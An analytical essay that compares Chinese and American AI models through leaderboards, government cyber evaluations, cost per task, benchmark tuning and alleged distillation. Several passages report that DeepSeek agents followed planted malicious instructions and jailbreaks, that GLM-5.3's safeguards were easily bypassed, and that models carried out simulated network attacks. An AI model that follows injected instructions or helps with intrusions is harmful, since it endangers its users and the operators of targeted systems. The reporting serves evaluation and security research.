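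The firm argues that its index is more useful than any other single measure for comparing language models. The firm tests every model itself under the same conditions, and the tasks resemble paid work more closely than most exam questions do. But the tests are in English and mainly text-based. Yu Xiaohui, a former president of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, says Chinese models can have an advantage in Chinese-language tasks, which this index would not measure.

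### Where the 3% came from

In October the state-owned newspaper China Daily reported that China's AI gap with the US had narrowed to around 3%, the lowest on record. Its article *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) attributes the figure to Bloomberg Intelligence, the research arm of the financial news company Bloomberg. In the same series, the gap was 15% earlier in the year, 9% in May and 6% in June. The fall to 3% followed DeepSeek's release of V4.1-Flash in September.

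The series appears to be based on LiveBench, a benchmark whose maintainers regularly replace its questions so that models cannot answer from memory. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), a ChinaTechNews article about the June figure, mentions that two Chinese models had entered LiveBench's global ranking. Neither article explains how Bloomberg Intelligence calculates the gap.

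A percentage gap between average scores will shrink as both countries' models approach full marks. If the leader answers 90% of questions correctly and the follower 87.3%, the follower's score is 3% lower, but it makes 27% more mistakes.

Robert Lea, the Bloomberg Intelligence analyst behind the series, emphasizes how the gap is changing more than how large it is. Z.ai's GLM-5.2 came first in a global ranking for agentic coding, and Lea took Kimi K3 as a sign that this was not an isolated result. He argues that the speed at which Chinese companies are catching up raises doubts about how long the American lead can last and could win them more market share. A series calculated the same way every month is decent evidence of a trend, even if the percentage itself is hard to interpret.

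The model that brought the gap down to 3% trails by much more on other tests. An October update of V4.1-Flash scored 32 on version 5 of the Artificial Analysis index, 26 points behind the leader and below Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Measures also disagreed in the spring, when Stanford HAI put the gap at 2.7% for March and Bloomberg put it at 9% for May.

### Moonshot's own results

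When Moonshot launched K3, it published a table of results on 35 benchmarks. Developers choose which tests to include in such tables and how to run them. 이 (2026), in *[시론] K3 쇼크, 절반의 진실과 네 가지 착시*, a column by an adjunct professor at Gachon University in South Korea, notes that the table's footnotes list different set-ups for different rows. The set-up includes the harness, which is the software that gives a model its tools and manages its memory during a task. A better harness can raise the score of an unchanged model.

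K3, for example, can take in a million tokens at once, but in Moonshot's results it scored higher when the software compressed its working material to about 300,000 tokens than when it received the full million. A customer who downloads the weights and runs them with default settings may therefore get a noticeably weaker system than the one Moonshot tested.

Moonshot named two models as stronger than K3, though it was free to claim first place. Its results showed weaknesses in difficult software engineering and graduate-level science. Artificial Analysis then ranked K3 third, behind the same two models.

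Benchmark scores like these leave out how long a model takes and what the work costs. They may also hide how it behaves when it does not know something. On a test of factual knowledge, Artificial Analysis found that K3 answered 46% of questions correctly, up from 33% for Kimi K2.6. But its hallucination rate, or how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should have admitted ignorance, was also higher, at 51% compared with 39%.

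### What a finished task costs

Token prices are a poor guide to total cost, because some models use far more tokens than others. As 이 argues, a model at half the token price saves the customer nothing if it uses twice as many tokens. In June Artificial Analysis began reporting the average cost of completing one task from its index. K3 cost $0.94 per task in July, slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 and about half as much as Claude Opus 4.8 at $1.80. K3 used roughly 130 million output tokens to complete the index, twice the average of 63 million for comparable models.

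K3 was also slow. Artificial Analysis reports that it took 56 minutes per task on AA-Briefcase, about two and a half times as long as Fable 5.

By late October K3.1 Pro was neither the best model nor the cheapest for its level. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi* puts its cost at $3.68 per task on version 5 of the index. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored nine points higher and cost $1.27. The two top-scoring models of October cost much more than K3.1 Pro, at $6.24 for GPT-6 Astra and $10.04 for Claude Opus 5.5. Fable 5.2 was later measured at $26.54.

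These figures are for each model's top setting. Most developers let customers choose how much effort a model puts into reasoning, and lower settings cost less but usually give worse answers. Opus 5.5 scored only 35 at its lowest setting, at a cost of $0.98 per task. A buyer comparing it with a Chinese model has to decide which setting to use for the comparison.

The most price-competitive Chinese models have been the smaller or older ones. In June, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 44 at $0.04 per task, while Opus 4.8 scored 56 at $1.78 per task.

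Whether the weaker model is good value depends on what a failure costs. It saves $1.74 per task, or $174 per hundred tasks. If it fails ten more of those hundred tasks than Opus 4.8 does, it is still the better buy as long as finding and fixing each failure costs less than $17.40. Sorting customer emails or writing code that automatic tests will check could easily meet that condition, but legal advice probably would not.

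Open weights have advantages that cost per task does not measure. A company can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model and keep using it if the developer changes its prices. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, which has only 27 billion parameters, scored 52 in August, the same as GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller model in the same family as Sol. Willison (2026) called the Qwen model "truly astonishing" for its size.

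Developers use the cheaper Chinese models heavily. In the 30 days to early October, V4.1-Flash was the most-used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to models from many companies, with about 85 trillion tokens processed. Z.ai's GLM-5.3-Flash came third with about 55 trillion. The ranking does not show that Chinese models lead the market as a whole, because it leaves out customers who buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, and counting tokens favours models that write longer answers.

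### Are Chinese models tuned to the tests?

A common explanation for Chinese models' high scores is that developers train for the tests. In the worst case, a model has seen the actual questions and answers during training, which researchers call contamination. Developers can also legitimately train a model heavily on similar tasks, but its score may then overstate how well it handles unfamiliar work.

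Epoch AI's finding that open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks supports the charge. So does the fact that the gap between the leading American and Chinese models grew as Artificial Analysis gave more weight to tests with private questions or answers. The firm raised their weight from 20% to 40% in early September, expressly to stop developers gaming the index, and to 60% in version 5.

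K3.1 Pro's coding results also look suspicious. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks are public, it scored 67%, the best result of any model and up from 13% for K3. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reported that it scored 25.5% on FrontierCode 2.0, a private test of whether a project's maintainers would accept a code change. Claude Opus 5.5 led that test with 46%. Heavy training on command-line tasks would produce this pattern even without contamination.

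However, Chinese models have also done well on private tests, where tuning to public questions cannot explain their scores. In July K3 came second to Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase, although Artificial Analysis relies on Claude, GPT and Gemini models to grade much of that test. On FrontierCode, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash scored 28%, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7%.

The biggest gaps in version 5 of the index are on two tests that are not private. K3.1 Pro scored 37% on HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert-level questions, against 68% for Opus 5.5. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a set of scientific research tasks, it scored 34% against 59%. Together, these tests account for nearly 7 of the 12 points between the two models, while the private tests of coding and physics account for less than 5.

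Terminal-Bench-Science is new, so developers had little time to tune their models for it. But HLE-Diamond is a cleaned-up version of a well-known public benchmark, so a model tuned to public tests should have done relatively well on it. Tuning may have raised K3.1 Pro's scores on some coding tests, but most of its deficit on the new index seems to come from weaker scientific and expert-level work.

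American developers have faced the same accusation. In 2025, critics said Meta had used specialised variants of its Llama 4 model to rank higher on leaderboards and might have trained the model on test questions. Meta disputed this.

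## Tests by the American and British governments

It is harder to tune a model to an unpublished test than to a public benchmark. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) have both tested Chinese models partly on unpublished tasks. CAISI's results put leading Chinese models about eight months behind the American frontier in April 2026 and about six months behind in June. AISI measured only cyber capability, meaning skill at finding and exploiting weaknesses in computer systems, and found a lag of four to seven months.

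### The 2025 reports

In September 2025 CAISI published results for DeepSeek's R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks. According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the best American model beat V3.1, the strongest of the three, on almost every benchmark. The gap was largest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more.

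Much of the announcement concerned security, and it gave no estimate of the lag in months. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as American frontier models to follow malicious instructions planted in their working material. R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a trick for getting round a model's refusals, compared with 8% for the American models. One American model did similar work to V3.1 at an average cost 35% lower.

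CAISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking two months later on eight benchmarks. The model nearly matched GPT-5 on general knowledge and beat it on one of two mathematics tests, by 93% to 92%. It scored 40% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while GPT-5 scored 74%, and even gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight model, did better than Kimi K2. R1 had scored 17% on the same exercises, so Chinese models had improved a great deal within the year.

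CAISI called K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release, but only a modest improvement on V3.1, particularly in cyber and mathematics. That seems harsh, because K2 Thinking gained about seven percentage points on each mathematics test and nearly 14 on one cyber benchmark, CVE-Bench, though it gained nothing on the other, Cybench.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro and CAISI's scale

In April 2026 CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five subjects. CAISI (2026) concluded that the model trailed the frontier by about eight months. CAISI later tested GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June, and reported the results in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). The table below gives both models' scores.

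| Benchmark | What it tests | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond | Hacking puzzles | 71% | 32% | 39% |
| PortBench (unpublished) | Rewriting programs in another language | 78% | 44% | 42% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (semi-private set) | Abstract puzzles | 79% | 46% | – |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing software faults | 81% | 74% | 75% |
| FrontierScience | Expert scientific reasoning | 79% | 74% | 75% |
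| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 96% | 90% | 91% |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | School competition mathematics | 100% | 97% | 99% |
| PUMaC 2024 | School competition mathematics | 96% | 96% | 96% |
| SMT 2025 | School competition mathematics | 99% | 96% | 98% |

V4 Pro was more than 30 percentage points behind GPT-5.5 on three benchmarks and within eight points on the other six. CAISI combines such results using a simple form of item response theory. Its method resembles Epoch AI's, but it fits the result of each task separately, whereas Epoch has only benchmark averages. CAISI expresses a model's capability and a task's difficulty in points, then uses the difference to calculate the model's chance of solving the task, with the same formula that Arena uses for its ratings.

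Each 400-point increase in score multiplies the odds of success by ten, where the odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 Pro scored 800, a 460-point gap that makes GPT-5.5's odds of success about 14 times V4 Pro's.

When GPT-5.5's odds of solving a task are fourteen times V4 Pro's, the gap between their success rates depends on how hard the task is. If V4 Pro has a 10% chance of solving it, GPT-5.5 should have a 61% chance. If V4 Pro's chance is 50%, GPT-5.5's is 93%, and if it is 90%, GPT-5.5's is just over 99%. A large difference in capability can therefore almost disappear on easy tests, as roughly happens in the mathematics rows of the table.

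V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. Chinese developers also took eight months to match GPT-5 on Epoch's index.

DeepSeek's own results made the model look much closer to the frontier, level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. The choice of benchmarks accounts for this six-month disagreement, which is too large to be random error. CAISI gives V4 Pro's score a margin of 28 points either way, equal to only about two weeks of progress at the American frontier, which had gained about 460 points in the eight months since GPT-5.

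CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have dropped those on which V4 Pro did well. Its weighting still affects the overall result. Each of the five subjects gets equal weight, split equally among its benchmarks. Cyber and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each in this evaluation, while mathematics had three. As a result, the three benchmarks with the largest gaps account for half the total weight. CAISI also estimated V4 Pro's CTF-Archive-Diamond score from part of the benchmark instead of running all 285 puzzles.

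The previous September's conclusion about cost no longer held. CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, the only American model with similar capability and a similar price per token. V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, with costs ranging from 53% less to 41% more.

### GLM-5.2

CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, and NIST (2026) published the assessment on 17 July. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was six months older, and similar in cyber capability to Opus 4.6, which was four months older.

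The drop from eight months to six may overstate how much Chinese models had gained since April, because CAISI changed its tests. The July report has no benchmark for abstract reasoning, which was one of V4 Pro's weakest subjects. CAISI also added ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University in which a model has to turn known flaws in a browser component into working attacks. GLM-5.2 scored 21%, GPT-5.5 41% and Claude Mythos Preview 57%.

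Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding. On PortBench, which Z.ai could not have seen, the model scored 42%, compared with 60% for the older Opus 4.6. But it came within about four percentage points of Opus 4.6 on SWE-Bench Verified, where the questions are public.

### AISI's estimate of the cyber lag

AISI has tracked the cyber capabilities of leading models since 2023. In July 2026, it published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, its first estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. The two open-weight models in the comparison, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, are Chinese.

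The institute used two kinds of test. One was a set of 70 short tasks, ranging from exercises for people with no security training to problems for experts with more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, which were released four months earlier. V4 Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

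The other test was a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been at the cyber frontier even when new.

The four-to-seven-month range therefore describes GLM-5.2 better than V4 Pro, whose lag on the long attack was probably more than seven months. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests. It also cannot tell whether a model stalls because it lacks the hacking skill for the next step or because it loses track of a long plan.

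AISI measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The tests were internal, so outsiders know only the range. In *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models*, Figueiredo (2026) reported in June that Andrew Strait, a senior AISI official, said open models might now be only five to seven months behind.

AISI cares about the lag because it gives defenders time to repair weaknesses before attackers can download an equally capable model. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* quotes AISI's February estimate that the length of the cyber tasks that frontier models could complete with 80% reliability had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. At that rate, a closed model with a lead of four to seven months can handle tasks about 1.8 to 2.8 times as long as the model behind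 it can.

The estimate is also of little use for predicting how soon open models would match the large advances that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. GLM-5.2 had caught up only with models that preceded those two, and AISI warned against assuming that later open models would catch up as quickly.

### The preliminary result for Kimi K3

The two governments tested Kimi K3 and published joint results on 23 July, a week after the launch and four days before Moonshot released the weights. They could run only some of their tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. The results appear in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

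K3's overall cyber score on CAISI's scale is based only on ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks. The other models' scores are based on more tests, covering more kinds of cyber work, so K3's score has a wider margin of error. K3 scored 32% on ExploitBench and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. CAISI had scored GLM-5.2 at 21% on the same benchmark six days earlier, so differences of a few percentage points between runs probably mean little.

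K3 did worst at the hardest part of the benchmark, taking full control of the target. It did this in none of the 41 tasks, while the most capable American models did it in about half. A model that usually gets partway to a working attack is much less useful to a criminal than one that completes it, so the percentage scores may understate the difference in practical risk.

On the same simulated network that AISI had used to test GLM-5.2, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* points out that later steps take longer and need more specialist knowledge, so K3 did less than 17/32 of the work.

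K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the two best closed models had completed it six and seven times. The institutes concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directed it and gave it a way in. But the simulated network had no defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms, so success there does not prove that K3 could break into a well-defended company.

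The joint assessment did not estimate the lag in months. K3 went further into the network than GLM-5.2, which had matched Opus 4.5, so its lag on that test was probably under eight months. The results do not allow a much narrower estimate. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests distillation (training on a stronger model's outputs) as a possible reason K3 was weaker here than elsewhere.

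### GLM-5.3 and the autumn tests

Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 on 14 August. According to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), the company considered the model so good at exploiting security flaws that it withheld the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards.

CAISI published an assessment of GLM-5.3's cyber capabilities on 17 September. CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. In Anthropic's own tests, simple techniques got past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time.

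Anthropic compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview because both can build complete attacks without human help. Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 a little over four months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April. If the two models were equally capable, Chinese developers would have caught up with Mythos Preview faster than AISI had felt able to predict. But two models that can both build complete attacks may still differ in capability, and Anthropic sells a product that competes with GLM-5.3.

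Tests by other organisations put GLM-5.3 further behind the frontier. Irregular, a private security company, found that GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. This was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, but still behind the leading models, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation on 30 October that found GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). These results agree that GLM-5.3 was a large advance for open-weight models, but they do not give a common figure for how far it trails the frontier.

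### Objections to the official tests

Outsiders cannot check an unpublished test for badly written questions or judge whether its tasks happen to suit American models. CAISI has described PortBench in only a few sentences, although in May it promised a fuller account. One reason to keep a test unpublished is that developers could train on it. Letting independent reviewers inspect the questions in private could allow outside scrutiny while largely avoiding that risk.

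Chinese models also trailed badly on two public benchmarks, CTF-Archive-Diamond and ExploitBench, so the American lead does not depend on secret questions. CAISI created CTF-Archive-Diamond, but ExploitBench came from a university.

The concern about CAISI's political position is harder to dismiss. Its work on Chinese models follows from President Trump's AI Action Plan. When it published the DeepSeek report, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". NIST has since renamed it the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, and its listed duties include assessing "adversary" systems and helping to ensure American dominance of international standards.

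An agency with that mandate might be tempted to choose tests or wording that make Chinese models look weak, and CAISI's description of K2 Thinking may be an example. But CAISI has also published findings that help Chinese developers, such as V4 Pro's low cost and GLM-5.2's better resistance to hijacking than other open-weight models. Britain's AISI put GLM-5.2 four months behind on short cyber tasks, the same lag CAISI estimated for its cyber capability as a whole. Britain is a close American ally, so this agreement is weaker evidence than agreement from a neutral country would be, but Epoch's data on GPT-5 also supports CAISI's estimate for V4 Pro.

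Token limits could also penalise Chinese models. CAISI allows each model one million weighted tokens per task on PortBench and CTF-Archive-Diamond. Output counts in full and input at a much lower rate, so a model that writes at length will run out sooner. Artificial Analysis found K3 to be unusually wordy, and other Chinese models may be too. CAISI does not report how often V4 Pro or GLM-5.2 hit the limit, so the size of this effect is unknown.

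A shortage of tokens does not seem to explain the gap, at least in AISI's network test. GLM-5.2 reached step 7 with slightly fewer tokens than any other model, kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled.

Equal token limits can also make Chinese models look less dangerous than they are, because their tokens are cheaper. AISI put the cost of one 100-million-token run at about $85 for Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for V4 Pro, so $85 would buy about 70 runs of V4 Pro. Repeated runs do not help if the model always gets stuck at the same step, but they could help a good deal with a model like K3 that succeeds occasionally.

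AISI says that it made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and that its results probably underestimate them slightly. A better harness or better instructions might have raised their scores. CAISI made some effort to do this. It ran V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 with the settings their developers recommended and checked that it could reproduce some of the developers' results. It also used Z.ai's suggested prompt for mathematics, without which GLM-5.2's scores were 5–10% lower. For longer tasks, however, it used the same general-purpose agent software for every model, which makes the comparison fair but may not show what any of the models can do with software designed for it.

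CAISI also switched off the American models' system-level safeguards for its July capability tests, because a blocked request would otherwise count as a failure. This makes sense for measuring capability, but the public cannot use the models without these safeguards. Therefore, the difference between what an ordinary attacker can do with a Chinese model and with an American one is smaller than it appears from these scores.

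### Why the official lag is longer than the leaderboards imply

Leaderboards and government tests use different tasks. Arena's visitors can ask easy questions, while CAISI gives a lot of weight to hacking, unfamiliar programming and, in April, abstract puzzles, where V4 Pro was weakest.

Whether the tester is independent of the developer probably affects the results too. DeepSeek and Z.ai placed their own models closer to the frontier than CAISI did, and GLM-5.2's lead over V4 Pro on SWE-Bench Verified disappeared on PortBench.

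CAISI's estimates are much closer to the average lag of about six months in Epoch's 2026 scores than to the lag of under two months that the Artificial Analysis index implied for K3 in July.

This comparison is incomplete because neither government has published an estimate of K3's overall capability. AISI said in July that it would test K3 more fully once the weights were released. In early December, GLM-5.3 was still the newest Chinese model on NIST's list of assessments, and its assessment covered only cyber capabilities. The latest official estimate of the overall lag is six months, for a model that Z.ai released in June.

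## What lets Chinese developers follow closely, and what holds them back

On most broad measures, Chinese developers trail the American frontier by four to eight months, despite having far less compute, the processing capacity for training and running models. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Chinese developers learn from work that others have paid for, use designs that need less compute, and allegedly train on the output of American models. There is good evidence that these methods help, but little on how much. Their main handicap is a shortage of advanced chips, which is easier to quantify.

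The Epoch essay applies the same test to each explanation: a technique narrows the gap only if it helps the follower more than the leader. If both benefit equally, a tenfold difference in compute stays tenfold.

### Learning from the leader

A company at the frontier spends heavily on ideas that fail. Competitors can skip many of those ideas once they see what works in its product. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other developers had their own within months, some using several times less training compute. Epoch estimates that DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train and guesses that o1 took ten times as many. This also happens outside language models. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, within seven months of its release.

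Much of the necessary knowledge is public, and some of the rest leaks. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, Toner (2026) notes that a valuable training secret may be only a few sentences long, and that researchers often take such secrets with them when they change jobs. Toner, a former OpenAI board member, leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). Open weights also help, because a company can start from another developer's trained model and pay only for the further training.

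Epoch estimates that even a developer that understood a new method on the day it appeared would need perhaps three months to train a model with it. This may be one reason the average lag described earlier has never fallen below four months.

Knowledge also flows in both directions. American companies can read Chinese papers and inspect Chinese weights, while Chinese companies cannot inspect closed American models. Sequoia Capital's *America's Open-Model Paradox* reports that the American developer Thinking Machines used text generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the early post-training of its model Inkling. Because American companies learn from Chinese research too, Epoch doubts that shared research could make up for a tenfold shortage of compute. But the leader has nobody ahead of it to copy, so the follower gains more from knowing which direction to take.

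### Efficient designs

In a mixture-of-experts model, a small component called a router scores the experts for each piece of text and sends it to the few with the highest scores. The total parameter count still determines how much memory the model needs, but the active count determines most of the arithmetic. A common approximation for training is

operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens of training text

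According to DeepSeek's technical report for V3, R1's base model, V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens of text. The formula gives about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, close to Epoch's estimate for R1. A model that used all 671 billion parameters for every token would have needed 18 times as many operations, but it would probably also have been better, so the real saving in compute is smaller.

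Chinese developers have since moved to using even smaller fractions of their models.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Share active |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 671 billion | 37 billion | 5.5% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 3.2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 552 billion | 8–16 billion | 1.4–2.9% |
| MiniMax M4 | 2.74 trillion | 66 billion | 2.4% |

Kimi K3 uses only 1.8% of its experts at a time.

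DeepSeek has also published two widely noticed techniques. Multi-head latent attention compresses the notes a model keeps on the text it has already read, which saves memory when it serves many users. Group relative policy optimisation makes reinforcement learning cheaper. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for good results, and many methods train a second model to estimate how well each attempt should have gone. DeepSeek's method has the model answer the same question several times and compares each reward with the group:

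advantage of an answer = (its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation

Training then makes answers with a positive advantage more likely, and no second model is needed.

A shortage of compute gives Chinese researchers a strong reason to look for ways to use less of it. However, a company with more compute can test more ideas, and some inventions save more compute in larger training runs. Epoch also finds that OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does, after adjusting for living costs. It thinks the leading companies are more likely to find new efficiencies first.

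K3 is weak evidence of superior design. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* cites a remark by the head of the coding company Cursor that Claude Opus and GPT models were about the size of Cursor's own 1.5-trillion-parameter model. The article takes this to mean Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4. If that is right, K3 needed nearly twice as many parameters as Opus 4.8 to beat it on some benchmarks. K3 also used an unusually large number of tokens. DeepSeek's low cost per task is better evidence of Chinese efficiency, but its models are further behind the frontier.

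### How distillation works

Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs or judgements of a stronger "teacher". A developer that wants to improve its model's programming, for example, writes or generates many thousands of programming tasks and sends them to the teacher. It then throws out the bad answers and trains the student to predict the rest, token by token. The student picks up some of the teacher's skill without its developer having to pay experts to write the examples.

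Google researchers described a more exact method in 2015, in which the student model learned to match the probability that the teacher gave to every possible answer. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* explains that commercial services do not reveal those probabilities, so what people now call distillation is training on synthetic data.

A teacher can also grade the student's attempts at a task against a list of criteria, and the grades become the reward in reinforcement learning. Anthropic alleges that DeepSeek used Claude this way and also had it write out the reasoning that might lie behind a finished answer, which would be useful for training a reasoning model.

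Companies routinely distil their own models. Google, for example, distils its small Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models. The dispute is over distilling another company's models without permission. The American companies' terms forbid customers from using outputs to train competing models, and Anthropic does not offer Claude commercially in China.

DeepSeek has shown how effective the technique can be with its own teacher. It used R1's answers to train several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models.

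| Model | Active parameters | AIME (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 37 billion | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Student | 32 billion | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Student | 7 billion | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Student | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 33.8% |

About 4 billion tokens are enough to do this, a tiny amount by the standards of language-model training. On MATH, an easier mathematics test, distillation gave results that would otherwise have taken roughly hundreds of times more pre-training compute, but on GPQA it reduced the compute needed only several-fold. Epoch tentatively guesses that the reduction across a broad range of skills is also several-fold, though less than tenfold.

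Reinforcement learning limits how much a student model can gain from a stronger model's outputs, because the student has to learn from its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the computing. Beren (2026) argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, from experience at the AI company Zyphra, that distilled text mostly gives a model a starting point. The larger gains come later, when the model is trained on tasks whose answers a program can check. A developer without the chips for that stage cannot make up for the shortage by sending more queries to Claude.

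### What the American side alleges

In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts between them. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba in a letter seen by Reuters. Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, accused Moonshot in July.

| Accuser and date | Accused | Exchanges with Claude | Alleged targets |
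|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February 2026 | DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading, politically sensitive questions |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, vision |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding by agents, use of tools |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | Help in reaching the level of Mythos Preview |
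| Kratsios, July 2026 | Moonshot AI | No figure reported | Claude Fable, for use in Kimi K3 |

The Alibaba campaign ran from 22 April to 5 June and used almost 25,000 accounts, according to Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. It averaged about 640,000 exchanges a day, or more than 1,100 per account over the whole period.

Anthropic says it traced the first three campaigns through internet addresses, payment details and other account data. Some of the data matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. Anthropic released a new model while MiniMax was still collecting answers, and MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. These details make the accusations credible, but Anthropic has not published the underlying records, and it competes with the companies it accuses.

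OpenAI made similar claims about DeepSeek. It suspected DeepSeek of extracting hidden reasoning from OpenAI's models to build R1, and in February 2026 it told a US House committee that DeepSeek had disguised its access by using third-party services. Google also published evidence of distillation attempts that month.

The White House adopted the accusation in a memorandum of 23 April, which called distillation by entities in China deliberate and "industrial-scale", according to Fudan University. On 22 July Kratsios wrote that Moonshot had distilled Fable to develop K3. According to Quartz (2026), he said the company had built an internal platform that could switch quickly between ways of reaching American models to avoid detection.

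Moonshot launched K3 only 37 days after Fable 5 went on general sale. A model of K3's size takes months to train, so unless Moonshot had earlier access to Fable, its answers could have influenced only the last stages of K3's post-training. However, Moonshot could have used older Claude models for longer.

Alibaba did not immediately respond to Reuters. Most public replies have come from the Chinese government. Its embassy in Washington called the April claims "pure slander", PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns* reported. After the accusation against Moonshot, the commerce ministry said the Americans had no actual evidence and were applying a double standard, since many American companies had distilled Chinese models. In the same statement, which CSET translated as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*,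 the ministry also called distillation widespread in both countries.

The ministry also argued that Chinese models come out too soon after American ones for copying to explain them. This is a reasonable objection to the claim that K3 was mainly a copy of Fable, but it does not rule out distillation in general, because a developer can collect another model's answers and train on them within weeks.

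### Why nobody has measured its contribution

To measure the effect of distillation, a developer would have to train the same model with and without the distilled data. A company that had broken a supplier's terms would be unlikely to publish the comparison. The American companies can count only the suspicious queries they detect, and they cannot see how the answers were used.

The number of queries is a poor guide to how much a developer gains from them. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert, in his newsletter Interconnects, assumes 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimates that Moonshot and MiniMax collected 150 to 400 billion tokens, which he thinks could meaningfully improve post-training. By comparison, his team fine-tuned its open model, Olmo 3, on 20 billion tokens. He dismisses DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but if they were also 25,000 tokens long, they would total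 nearly 4 billion tokens, about as much as it takes to distil R1 into a Qwen model. Much also depends on how well the data suits the model being trained. Researchers have often found that training a model on answers from a particular stronger model made it worse.

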